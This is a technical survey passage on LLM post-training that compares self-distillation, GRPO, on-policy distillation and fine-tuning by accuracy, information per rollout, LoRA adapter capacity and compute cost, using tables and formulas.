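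Several 2026 studies found this effect. According to a summary by Adhinarta and colleagues, groups led by Kim, Kaur and Pan showed that self-distillation suppresses expressions of uncertainty, weakens a model's ability to correct itself and shortens its reasoning in ways that lower accuracy. Two other groups, led by Nguyen and Harne, found that the self-teacher can't reliably tell the student's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. Together, these findings suggest that the method shortens sound reasoning without correcting faulty reasoning. Accuracy on competition mathematics also fell when He and colleagues applied SDFT to Qwen3-4B with thinking on.

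Shorter reasoning can also be more accurate. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's responses were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, and often more accurate. On one chemistry question, the GRPO model repeated itself for 5,549 tokens and chose the wrong option, while the SDPO model chose the right one in 764 tokens. These were multiple-choice questions, where long checking may help less than in competition mathematics. Self-distillation sometimes shortens reasoning only slightly. SDFT reduced Olmo-3-7B-Think's responses on medical questions from 4,612 tokens to 4,180, while accuracy rose by 12.5 points.

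### Replies and newer variants

#### Keeping the task reward

*Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) points out that without a check on the final answer, an imperfect teacher can reinforce plausible-looking tokens in a response that is wrong as a whole. It therefore combines self-distillation with GRPO's advantages and a KL penalty towards a reference model. It reports better stability and accuracy than either GRPO-style training or self-distillation.

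Hübotter and colleagues had already tried a weighted average:

A = λ A_GRPO + (1 − λ) A_SDPO

In the earlier example of eight attempts at the pencil problem, every token of a wrong attempt had an unscaled advantage of −0.25. With λ = 0.9, the faulty 28 gets 0.9 × (−0.25) + 0.1 × (−3.0) ≈ −0.53, and the correct 36 gets about −0.22. The mixture still penalizes the correct multiplication, but less than half as much as the faulty subtraction. It beat SDPO on Qwen3-0.6B, where the self-teacher was weak, and did slightly worse on Qwen3-8B. The comparison used LiveCodeBench's training problems, so it may understate what the task reward contributes on new problems.

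In some contrastive variants, such as one by Pan and colleagues, the task reward determines whether a response becomes more or less likely, and the self-teacher only adjusts how much of the update each token receives. Adhinarta and colleagues left these variants out of their re-test because they don't rely on the self-distillation loss alone.

#### Comparing the teacher with and without its hint

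*Behavioral Traits as Privileged Supervision for Self-Distilled Reasoning* (2026), from November, drops the solution altogether. Its teacher reads a general instruction to justify claims, check uncertain steps and correct mistakes. For each rollout of T tokens, the trainer measures how much this instruction z changes the teacher's view of the text:

s = (1/T) Σₜ log [q(yₜ | x, z, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / q(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

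Because both probabilities come from the same teacher, the ratio isolates the effect of the instruction. If the instruction makes a right response more likely or a wrong one less likely, the student trains towards the teacher, with a weight proportional to the size of s. If the instruction does the opposite, the student trains weakly away from the teacher, or not at all if the rollout ran out of space.

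The table shows average accuracy on three sets of competition problems.

| Model | Before | GRPO | OPSD | SDPO | Instruction as hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.3 | 53.7 | 53.3 | 51.5 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0 | 75.8 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.7 | 77.7 | 78.5 | 77.3 | 79.6 |

The new method beats the best alternative at every size, by 0.5 to 2.2 points. The researchers chose each method's checkpoint by its score on these same test problems, which makes leads this small less certain. But the result fits the re-test's finding that a teacher can help without reading the solution.

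#### Replacing the solution with a vote

*On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the most common answer among the student's own rollouts as correct. If at least half of the rollouts agree on that answer, one of them goes into the teacher's prompt, and the teacher scores the rollouts that disagree. If five of eight attempts at the pencil problem ended in 29, the other three would provide the training text. If five ended in the wrong answer, 28, training would push the student further towards that error.

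On five mathematics benchmarks with thinking off, this method beat OPSD by 3.2 points with Qwen3-4B and 2.3 with Qwen3-8B. With thinking on, it led by 0.9 points on the smaller model and tied on the larger. A verified solution is therefore not essential. But the content of the hint may still matter, because a majority answer is often right. Testing that would require a run with another problem's solution in the prompt.

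### Controls to ask for

A higher score after self-distillation does not establish that the privileged information caused it. The following checks would rule out the main alternatives:

- The test problems should be absent from training. Hidden tests for familiar problems don't count.
- The same training should be run with no privileged information and with material from another problem. If the gain survives both, the information was not its source.
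- Teacher and student should use the same reasoning mode, or a separate run should measure what the difference in mode contributes. A teacher-free penalty on unlikely tokens, like Ding and Zhang's, can show whether training merely revived an old skill.
- Fine-tuning on the hinted teacher's own correct responses should be among the baselines, since it uses the same information without token-level scoring.
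- GRPO should train until it stops improving, with its learning rate tuned as carefully as that of self-distillation. A comparison at 80 steps would have favored SDPO, and one at 200 would have favored GRPO on Qwen.
- The researchers should choose checkpoints on separate validation problems and report several seeds.
- Accuracy in other subjects and the length of responses should appear beside the main score, with a sample of the reasoning to show whether the student still checks its work.

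## How much supervision each method gives

Supervision density measures how many judgments a method gives, and information theory can help estimate how much a model can learn from them. Its unit is the bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Learning that an event with probability p has happened gives −log₂ p bits, so less likely events give more information.

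### Bits per rollout

John Schulman's *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) argues that a model trained with policy gradients learns a bounded number of bits from each rollout, however long it is. In supervised learning, the amount grows with the length of the demonstration, because every token is a separate target.

The argument treats the reward function R as unknown and asks how much one update reveals about it. For a rollout y with advantage A, the update is

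G = A · S, where S = ∇ log π(y|x)

The student wrote y, so S depends only on the student's own probabilities and on chance. All the news about R is in A. Let I be mutual information, the amount one quantity reveals about another, and H entropy, the average information in a quantity. Given everything that happened earlier in training,

I(G; R) ≤ I(S, A; R) = I(A; R | S) ≤ H(A) ≤ log₂ B

The first step holds because multiplying S by A cannot add information. The equality holds because S alone contains no information about R. In the last step, B is the number of values the advantage can take. If the advantage takes two values, one for a right answer and one for a wrong answer, the limit is 1 bit.

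Schulman's reinforcement learning run on MATH used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, so the model could learn at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts give 5.3 million bits, about 0.7 megabytes. Schulman roughly estimates that supervised data contains 1 bit per token, which would put the 14 billion tokens of OpenThoughts3 at about 14 billion bits.

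For problems with a single right answer, even these limits are loose. Anyone who knows the answer can work out every verdict, so all the verdicts on a problem together reveal no more than the answer does. Verdicts on a question with five options provide at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits in total, whether the student attempts it three times or 300. In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO used 19,200 verdicts on only 100 puzzles, and the student still improved on new ones. Much of that improvement must have come from computation, as the student tried many lines of reasoning and training reinforced those that reached the known answers.

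### One response of 4,000 tokens

The table applies the same reasoning to a single response, except that a ranking covers several responses at once.

| Signal | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, 50% pass rate | H(0.5) | 1 |
| Pass or fail, 1% pass rate | H(0.01) | 0.08 |
| Ranking of 4 responses | log₂ 4! | at most 4.6 |
| Ranking of 9 responses | log₂ 9! | at most 18.5 |
| Demonstration | 4,000 × about 1 | about 4,000 |
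| Teacher's score on every token, rounded to 8 levels | 4,000 × log₂ 8 | at most 12,000 |

A **pass-or-fail** verdict with pass rate p has entropy H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). At a pass rate of 1%, a pass gives 6.6 bits but happens once in 100 attempts, and each failure gives only 0.014 bits. The average is 0.08 bits per attempt.

Four responses can be ranked in 24 orders and nine in 362,880, so a ranking gives at most about 1.1 bits per response for four and 2.1 for nine. A ranking of nine yields 36 training pairs but far fewer than 36 bits, because many of the pairs follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Labelers also make mistakes. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If they shared the same preferences and erred independently, each was right about 84% of the time, and one comparison gave only about 0.36 bits about those preferences.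 The rankings for all 33,207 prompts contained at most about 150,000 bits if each prompt had four responses, or 610,000 if each had nine. PPO then trained on 256,000 rollouts, but the reward model's scores could not add any information about the labelers beyond what was in the rankings.

**Demonstrations.** The information in a demonstration is the student's loss on it, measured in bits. If the student gave the token 29 in the pencil demonstration a probability of 0.2, that token contributes 2.3 bits. A token with a probability of 0.95 contributes 0.07 bits. The total is how much the student would have to store to memorize the text, which is more than it needs to learn the skill.

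In on-policy distillation, a teacher scores each token, so the advantage for a 4,000-token response is a list of 4,000 numbers. The upper bound on the information it provides therefore grows with the response's length. If each score takes one of eight levels, it contains at most 3 bits, and the bound is 12,000 bits. The choice of eight levels is arbitrary, and real scores contain less information because many of them are predictable.

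### Dense losses and new information

Self-generated rationales provide little new information, even though their loss is dense. When STaR or rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps a 4,000-token rationale, the loss covers all 4,000 tokens, just as it would for a demonstration. But the student generated those tokens itself, so the new information is whether the rationale passed the filter. As in reinforcement learning, this averages 1 bit per attempt at a 50% pass rate and 0.08 bits at 1%.

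Rationalization gives the student the right answer as a hint. If the answer is 29 and the student gave it a probability of 0.2, the hint contributes 2.3 bits. At a probability of 0.01, it contributes 6.6 bits. The rationale may be thousands of tokens long, but the student derives it from the problem and the hint, so it adds no outside information beyond the hint. A human who wrote out the same solution could have shown the student a method it didn't know.

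Without a filter or a hint, a model's own samples give it nothing new to learn. The average gradient on these samples is zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the average policy gradient unchanged. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered responses, the model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate.

A teacher can also score every token and still give little information. In Ding and Zhang's experiments, 29% of tokens had a score of exactly zero. Training only on the tokens the student had given the highest probability brought no noticeable improvement, and replacing the scores on those tokens with random numbers made no difference. Based on the teachers' error rates, the sign of the score on the final answer gives only about 0.12 bits of information about whether the answer is right with the 4-billion-parameter teacher,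 and 0.001 bits with the 235-billion-parameter one. An answer check would give 1 bit. The final answer is a poor place to judge a teacher, but the fixed penalty, which contains no information from a teacher, worked about as well as the smaller teacher's scores.

Most of the useful scores may sit on a few tokens. In *TIP*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) nearly matched full training with fewer than 10% of the tokens, choosing those where the student was confident and the teacher disagreed. In *Less is More* (2026), however, choosing tokens by disagreement, entropy or both did worse than ending rollouts early, and most of these rules did worse than training on whole rollouts.

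### Low-rank adapters as a test

If reinforcement learning supplies so few bits, a small number of trained parameters should be enough to hold them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) makes it possible to test this. It freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

For a matrix with m rows and n columns, B is m × r and A is r × n. The rank r sets the number of entries in B and A, and α is a constant. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while its rank-1 adapter has 8,192.

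*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured the capacity of adapters by training them to memorize random tokens, which no model can predict without storing them. Rank-1 adapters on two small Qwen2.5 models held 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter. Rank-1 adapters on all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B have about 3 million parameters, so at 2 bits per parameter they could hold about 6 million bits, almost 19 times the 320,000 bits of the MATH run.

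Schulman varied the LoRA rank from 1 to 512 and tuned the learning rate separately for each setting. In reinforcement learning on GSM8K and MATH, rank 1 reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. On a larger and harder mathematics set, Qwen3-8B-Base learned at almost the same pace at every rank tested, and its reasoning lengthened similarly.

In supervised fine-tuning on large instruction and reasoning datasets, by contrast, high-rank LoRA adapters kept up with full fine-tuning, while lower-rank ones fell behind after a number of steps that depended on their rank. This is expected when the data contains more information than an adapter can hold. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 400,000 reasoning examples, a rank-32 adapter ended 13% behind full fine-tuning. The adapter could hold roughly 200 million bits, and the data contained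 several billion. After on-policy distillation, the gap was 6%. Part of the 13% gap may have come from using large batches, which work poorly with LoRA.

Other results are less favorable to small adapters. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that rank-1 adapters severely limited what a model learned from verifiable rewards. Even at rank 32, LoRA raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 40.5% to only 42.5%, compared with 44.9% for full fine-tuning. But the main comparison used the same learning rate for every method, and Schulman found that the best rate for LoRA is about ten times that for full fine-tuning. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), high-rank LoRA collapsed under GRPO, which a shortage of capacity can't explain. The paper attributes the collapse to a combination of batch size, run length and learning-rate schedule.

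In *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (2026), a Stanford course project, Gernitis tested the prediction by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with one reward per response, one per reasoning step, or one per token from a teacher. Each was tried with LoRA ranks from 1 to 256 and with full fine-tuning. Rank 1 was enough in all three cases. With one reward per response, rank 1 scored 55.0% and full fine-tuning scored 55.3%. With a teacher, rank 1 scored 42.7% and full fine-tuning scored 42.0%. Gernitis concludes that the capacity argument is false.

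The experiment was probably too small to show that. A rank-1 adapter on a model of this size has about a million parameters, which can store about 2 million bits. The distillation runs covered at most 100 × 16 × 1,536 ≈ 2.5 million tokens, so at 1 bit per token, the teacher's scores would barely have filled the adapter. The test set also had only 100 problems. The rewards differed most clearly in stability. Under the per-step reward, the model learned to write more and more steps until it no longer gave an answer, and accuracy fell from almost 50% to zero.

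### Reasoning with 13 trained parameters

How far can the adapter shrink? Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went well below rank 1 with a method called TinyLoRA:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a decomposition of W into its main directions, and the matrices P are random. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Many weight matrices can share these numbers, so the whole model can have as few as one trained parameter.

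Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K gave these scores:

| Trained parameters | GRPO | Fine-tuning on written solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The gain came from changing thirteen parameters of 16 bits each, which hold 208 bits in total. The run used about 90,000 rollouts, so a limit of one bit per rollout would have allowed about 90,000 bits, far more than the parameters could hold.

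Some of that gain may come only from changes in how the model presents its answers. In runs with a different setup, the same model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K before this training. The harder tests are better evidence. Training 13 parameters on difficult MATH problems raised the average over six benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training 196 parameters raised it to 53.2%, and full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2%.

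Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. Llama models improved less than Qwen models with updates of the same size, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. All the experiments were in mathematics. The comparison with fine-tuning also changes two things at once, since the written solutions were not the model's own text.

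An update of a few hundred bits can't memorize thousands of answers, so success on the training problems must carry over to similar ones to some extent. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to turn this idea into guarantees about performance on new problems.

### Distilling a reinforcement-learned policy

To compare sparse and dense training signals aimed at the same result, Thinking Machines first trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, using a rank-128 adapter. It then used the trained model as the teacher for on-policy distillation into a fresh copy of the base model.

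Reinforcement learning took 70 steps to reach its final level on AIME 2024. Distillation reached the same level in fewer than 10, and the reverse KL fell almost to zero. Thinking Machines estimates that distillation took 7 to 10 times fewer steps and 50 to 100 times less compute. The compute saving is larger because distillation also worked with shorter rollouts and smaller batches. Reinforcement learning needs rollouts long enough to finish, and it needs more of them because its gradient is noisier.

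The saving doesn't count the training that produced the teacher. The setup was also ideal for distillation, because the student and teacher had the same architecture and the student could already produce the teacher's outputs. If learning speed were proportional to the number of bits, a signal with thousands of times as many bits per rollout should have cut the number of steps by far more than a factor of 10.

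Thinking Machines explains the result by describing reinforcement learning as a search that uses most of its compute to try out strategies and find which ones work. Once the search has found a good strategy, a student model can learn it directly and skip the intermediate ones.

### The value of a bit

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) extends the comparison to pretraining. Picking one token from a large vocabulary takes about 16 bits. Word frequencies reduce that to about 11, and context leaves a well-trained model with about 3 bits to learn per token. In reinforcement learning, a 10,000-token reasoning rollout gives at most 1 bit in total, and a million-token agent rollout may give no more. Ord concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

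Dwarkesh Patel, in *bits per sample*, added the pass rate, the student's chance of answering correctly, to the calculation. At a pass rate of 1 in 100,000, seeing the right answer gives 16.6 bits, while a right-or-wrong verdict on an attempt gives 0.00018 bits on average. At a pass rate of 50%, both give 1 bit. Patel argues that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same compute, so a model spends most of its training at pass rates where verdicts give almost no information. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on pretraining, or on a careful ordering of problems, to bring the pass rate into a useful range.

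The weak point of these comparisons is that they count every bit equally. A demonstration of the pencil problem also reveals whether its writer preferred "3×12" or "12×3", and "answer 29" or "29 pencils are left". Each of those choices can contain as much information as the subtraction, but none of it helps to solve the problem. A verdict contains at most 1 bit, which records whether the attempt succeeded. A few bits about the task can therefore be more useful than thousands about incidental wording, provided the model can already almost do the task. Ord and Patel both accept part of this. Patel calls the bits from reinforcement learning "very valuable", and Ord notes that the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little.

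Morris and colleagues describe how a policy gradient separates useful information from irrelevant information. Over many rollouts, features that lead to success occur more often with a high reward, so their updates add up, while the updates for irrelevant features cancel out. A demonstration has no reward, so the student has to treat every token as equally worth learning.

This explains an advantage over training on text from other writers. It can't explain why GRPO sometimes beats fine-tuning on the student's own filtered rollouts, because on fresh samples both methods have the same average gradient except for how they weight each problem.

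### What the count predicts

The bit count is most reliable as a limit on what a student can learn from outside. Tan and colleagues tested this by hiding secrets, such as "What is the code of user80400?" with the answer 49, in the training data for a simple reading task. They trained the same kind of adapter on this data with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. Fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit secrets and 60% of that in the eight-digit ones, while GRPO stored none. With GRPO, the student sampled 1,536 answers for a two-digit secret that appeared 64 times, and at most 10 were right. It never sampled a correct eight-digit secret.

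GRPO can store answers that the student already produces often, because the rollout it reinforces contains the whole answer, even though the verdict may be only one bit. On three-digit addition, where the untrained model was right 77% of the time, fine-tuning and GRPO both reached about 94%. Fine-tuning stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and GRPO stored about 57.

A high bit count doesn't guarantee effective training. On-policy distillation with reverse KL scores every token, yet Tang and Yang's student models hardly learned new facts from it, because they almost never wrote the right digits. Self-distillation can give a dense, low-noise gradient that points away from higher reward. The bit count also doesn't measure how broadly a model will improve. Ord suspects that reinforcement learning's few bits are enough to make a model very capable in the areas a developer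 trains, but that its gains elsewhere will be weaker.

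## What each method costs and how to combine them

A training signal with more information per rollout can still take more resources overall, because producing that information takes resources too. Post-training uses resources in five main ways: collecting human labels, generating text, scoring it, updating the student, and building any other model the method needs, such as a teacher or a reward model.

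### The cost of a token

Engineers measure computing in FLOPs (floating-point operations, such as a multiplication) or in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for an hour). As a rule of thumb, a model uses 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and 6 for each token it trains on. The table applies this rule to a student with P parameters and a teacher with Q.

| Method | What people supply | Writing a token | Scoring it | Training on it | Other models to build |
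|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning, human text | Demonstrations | – | – | 6P | None |
| Instruction tuning, teacher text | Prompts | 2Q, once | – | 6P | Teacher |
| RLHF with PPO | Comparisons | 2P | Reward, reference and value models | 6P, plus the value model's update | Reward model |
| Filtered rationales | Answers | 2P per attempt | Answer check | 6P if kept | None |
| GRPO | Answers or tests | 2P | Answer check | 6P | None |
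| On-policy distillation | Prompts | 2P | 2Q | 6P | Teacher |
| Self-distillation | Solutions, demonstrations or error messages | 2P | 2P | 6P | None |

For each token of the two responses, DPO costs 6P for the update and 2P for the reference model's probability.

The compute needed for filtered rationales depends on how often the student succeeds. With a success rate p, each kept rationale takes 1/p attempts on average, so the compute per kept token is 2P/p + 6P. That is 10P at a success rate of 50% and 206P at 1%, where nearly all the compute goes into attempts that the filter discards. Rationalization can save compute because a hinted attempt that succeeds the first time needs only 8P per token.

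FLOPs are a poor guide to running time because a model has to write tokens one after another but can score or train on a whole text at once, which uses the hardware much better. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, measured this for on-policy distillation with teachers the same size as the student. Writing the rollouts should take a fifth of the FLOPs by the rule of thumb, but it took 86.5 to 96.0% of the time, partly because in some tasks the student had to wait for a simulated environment to respond.

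### The price of human labels

According to Lambert's textbook, one human preference judgment costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. A judgment from a strong language model costs less than a cent. At $1 to $10 per prompt, InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings would cost between $33,000 and $330,000. The upper end is more realistic because each ranking covered four to nine responses.

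A demonstration usually costs more than a comparison because someone has to write it. A demonstration that takes 20 minutes to write costs $10 at $30 an hour, so 12,725 of them, the number in InstructGPT's set, would cost about $127,000. The $30 wage is an assumption, and doctors or mathematicians charge far more.

Instruction tuning and PPO for InstructGPT together took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. For the 175-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days (about 4.2×10²⁰ FLOPs) for instruction tuning and 60 (about 5.2×10²¹ FLOPs) for PPO, against 3,640 for pretraining. PPO used about 12 times as much compute as instruction tuning.

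Reasoning models have moved spending from labels to computing. DeepSeek put the post-training of R1, including R1-Zero, at 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That excludes the cost of the base model and of the staff who collected problems and built tests for them.

### An 8B student with a 32B teacher

Suppose a student with 8 billion parameters learns from a teacher with 32 billion by on-policy distillation, with rollouts of 4,000 tokens. Each rollout costs:

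- Student writes it: 2 × 8×10⁹ × 4,000 = 0.64×10¹⁴ FLOPs
- Student trains on it: 6 × 8×10⁹ × 4,000 = 1.92×10¹⁴ FLOPs
- Teacher scores it: 2 × 32×10⁹ × 4,000 = 2.56×10¹⁴ FLOPs

The student's two items together take the same amount of compute as the teacher's one, because the teacher has four times as many parameters but uses a quarter as much compute per parameter.

Thinking Machines raised its student from 60% to 70% on AIME 2024 using roughly 307,000 rollouts, four for each of about 77,000 prompts. By the estimate above, that takes 7.9×10¹⁹ FLOPs for the teacher and the same for the student. The published figures are 8.4×10¹⁹ and 8.2×10¹⁹, so the assumed length of 4,000 tokens is probably close to the real average, although the estimate ignores the extra compute that attention requires in long texts.

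A GRPO rollout of the same length takes this student 2.56×10¹⁴ FLOPs, half as many as a distillation rollout, so distillation saves compute only if it needs fewer or shorter rollouts.

### Two reported savings

Thinking Machines reproduces the Qwen3 comparison described earlier, and the table adds GPU-hours and a second benchmark to it. Reinforcement learning and distillation each started from a fine-tuned student.

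| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on teacher text | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Song and Zheng point out that the 1,800 GPU-hours exclude building the stronger teacher. Distillation takes 16,120 fewer GPU-hours than reinforcement learning, so it still saves compute if building a teacher for this one student takes less than that. If the same teacher served six students with similar savings, the limit would be about 97,000 GPU-hours. A developer who wants the large model anyway can leave its training out of the comparison, and so can anyone who downloads it.

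Thinking Machines claims a saving of 9 to 30 times in its own experiment, compared with the extrapolation to 2 million fine-tuning prompts described earlier.

| Training | Teacher FLOPs | Student FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| First 400,000 prompts, reaching 60% | 8.5×10²⁰ | 3.8×10²⁰ |
| Further fine-tuning, to an estimated 70% | 3.4×10²¹ | 1.5×10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation instead, reaching 70% | 8.4×10¹⁹ | 8.2×10¹⁹ |

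If the teacher's texts already exist, fine-tuning takes only the student's 1.5×10²¹ FLOPs. Distillation takes 1.66×10²⁰ for the student and teacher together, a ninth as many. If the trainer also has to generate the texts, fine-tuning takes 4.9×10²¹, about 30 times as many as distillation. In GPU-hours, Thinking Machines puts the ratio at 18 to 1, because the teacher can score finished texts very efficiently.

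These ratios cover only the step from 60% to 70%. Distillation also needed the first 400,000 prompts, and adding the compute for them to both sides reduces the saving to 3.4 times if generating the baseline's texts is not counted and 4.4 times if it is. Nobody ran the baseline, and its texts would have come from QwQ-32B, whereas the distillation teacher was Qwen3-8B. Thinking Machines counted the FLOPs as if the teacher were Qwen3-32B, which overstates the compute for its own run. The figures also leave out the compute used to train the teacher. This matters because Qwen3-8B is the finished version of the base model being trained, so the experiment recovered an ability that Qwen's developers had already spent compute to produce.

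Running a teacher can also take compute that would help the student more in ordinary training. Song and Zheng describe a pretraining experiment, *MiniPLM*, that gave every method the same training FLOPs, counting the teacher's. Because the teacher used some of those FLOPs, the on-policy method MiniLLM made fewer updates, and it did worse on average than ordinary pretraining at all three student sizes.

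### Fine-tuning as a serious competitor

On-policy distillation looks less efficient when compared with a carefully tuned baseline. Xie and colleagues trained specialists from a common starting model by reinforcement learning, then transferred their skills back into that model using either on-policy distillation or fine-tuning on the specialists' successful responses. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method. The best rates for fine-tuning were about five times those for on-policy distillation, so a shared rate would have put one method at a disadvantage.

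With Qwen3-8B, distillation and fine-tuning both recovered 98 to 99% of the specialists' gains. On a mixture of mathematics, instruction following and database tasks, distillation used 383 GPU-hours and fine-tuning used 26. On three agent tasks, where the student acts over many turns, distillation used 416 and fine-tuning used 18. The fine-tuning hours exclude generating the specialists' responses, but a trainer generates those only once and can reuse them in every later run.

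Xie and colleagues also repeated four published comparisons of on-policy distillation and fine-tuning (Open-MOPD, SKD, TCOD and ReOPD). They tuned both methods and used only successful responses for fine-tuning. The table shows on-policy distillation's lead in points.

| Comparison | Published lead | Lead after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| SKD | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| TCOD | 34.3 | 2.8 |
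| ReOPD | 6.0 | 0.1 |

For three of the four, they tuned on the same benchmarks they report, which inflates the results of both methods. Filtering mattered more here than in the experiments by Guha and colleagues. In the main study, keeping only successful responses improved recovery by 6.5 to 7.0 percentage points for fine-tuning and by at most 1.6 points for on-policy distillation.

The specialists in this study were versions of the student itself, so their responses were probably close to what the student would already write. That removes much of the mismatch on-policy training is meant to fix. But a larger teacher did not help on-policy distillation either. When 8-billion-parameter specialists taught a 1.7-billion-parameter student, fine-tuning recovered 92.5% and 99.3% of their gains on the two sets of tasks, while distillation recovered 77.4% and 73.3%. Distillation did less damage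 to the student's other abilities, which can justify the extra resources it requires.

The results from Qwen3 and Xie and colleagues are compatible, because Qwen3 found that distillation took less compute than reinforcement learning, while Xie and colleagues found that it took more than fine-tuning. Anyone with a good teacher model should therefore try filtered fine-tuning first and use rollouts only if it falls short.

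### Cheaper rollouts and stored scores

Since rollouts take most of the time, shortening them is the most direct saving. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) starts with short ones and lengthens them on a schedule. At training step k, the length limit is

Hₖ = min(T, H₀ + ΔH ⌊k/Δk⌋)

where T is the full length, H₀ the starting length, and ΔH the amount added every Δk steps. With a start of 1,000 tokens and another 1,000 added every 50 steps, the limit reaches 4,000 at step 150. Over 200 steps it averages 2,500, so the student writes at most 62.5% of the tokens it would have written at full length.

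Song and Zheng report measured savings for a similar method, FOPD. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base in 53.0 hours on eight A100 GPUs (424 GPU-hours), compared with 148.3 hours (1,186 GPU-hours) for full rollouts, and accuracy stayed within half a point. Very short rollouts hurt a weaker student on unfamiliar tasks. Training only on the early part of rollouts failed in a navigation task where later situations needed separate training.

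Storing the teacher's scores also means the teacher doesn't have to run during training. *Lightning-OPD*, another method in their survey, samples responses from the student once, before training, and has the teacher score them all. In the 8B example, five passes over the same rollouts would take 12.8×10¹⁴ FLOPs per rollout, half the 25.6×10¹⁴ needed to generate and score new ones for each pass. The stored scores can be reused in every later run that starts from the same student, such as runs to find the best learning rate.

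The responses become outdated as the student changes, so the method loses some of the benefit of on-policy training. The effect may be small, since a variant called Semi-OPD, which keeps the old responses and teacher scores but recomputes the student's probabilities, outperformed training on fresh rollouts in most of its mathematical experiments.

Scores are easy to store only for the tokens the student wrote. The 307,000 rollouts contain about 1.2 billion tokens, so storing one 4-byte score per token takes 5 gigabytes. Storing a score for every entry in a 100,000-token vocabulary at each position would take about 490 terabytes.

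### Merging specialists

Many developers now train one specialist per skill and combine them afterwards. Separate teams can then work with their own problems and rewards, but combining the specialists adds a stage. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, compared three ways to produce a single model. They trained specialists in mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and agent tasks, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

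Weight merging needs no training. If θ₀ is the starting model and θᵢ are the specialists, the merged model is

θ = θ₀ + λ Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀)

with λ = 0.6 in this study. Mixed reinforcement learning skips the specialists and trains one model on all five sets of problems. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation sends each of the student's rollouts to the specialist for its subject. Each cell in the table gives the 4B and 8B models in that order.

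| Approach | GPU-hours to combine | GPU-hours in total | Relative total | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate specialists | – | 5,220 / 4,670 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 63.9 / 53.8 |
| Weight merging | About 0 | 5,220 / 4,670 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 63.7 / 53.7 |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | – | 3,042 / 3,138 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 62.3 / 54.6 |
| Distillation | 741 / 899 | 5,960 / 5,569 | 1.14 / 1.19 | 63.3 / 53.2 |

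The distillation stage added 14 to 19% to the cost of training the specialists, and the two stages together were the most expensive route.

The averages are within 1.4 points of each other, but individual skills differ more. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, the 4B specialist scored 49.0, the distilled model 47.3, the merged one 41.0 and the mixed one 39.8. On the mathematics test AIME 2026, however, the 8B specialist scored 39.9, below distillation at 41.0 and mixed training at 47.2. Wu and colleagues attribute these differences to how much training on one subject improves the others. Mathematics, science and coding improve each other, so training on all three can beat a specialist. Instruction following gains little from the other subjects, and it made up only 19% of the prompts in the mixed run. Distillation protects such an isolated skill because a dedicated teacher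 scores it, but the distillation loss does not reward the student for surpassing that teacher.

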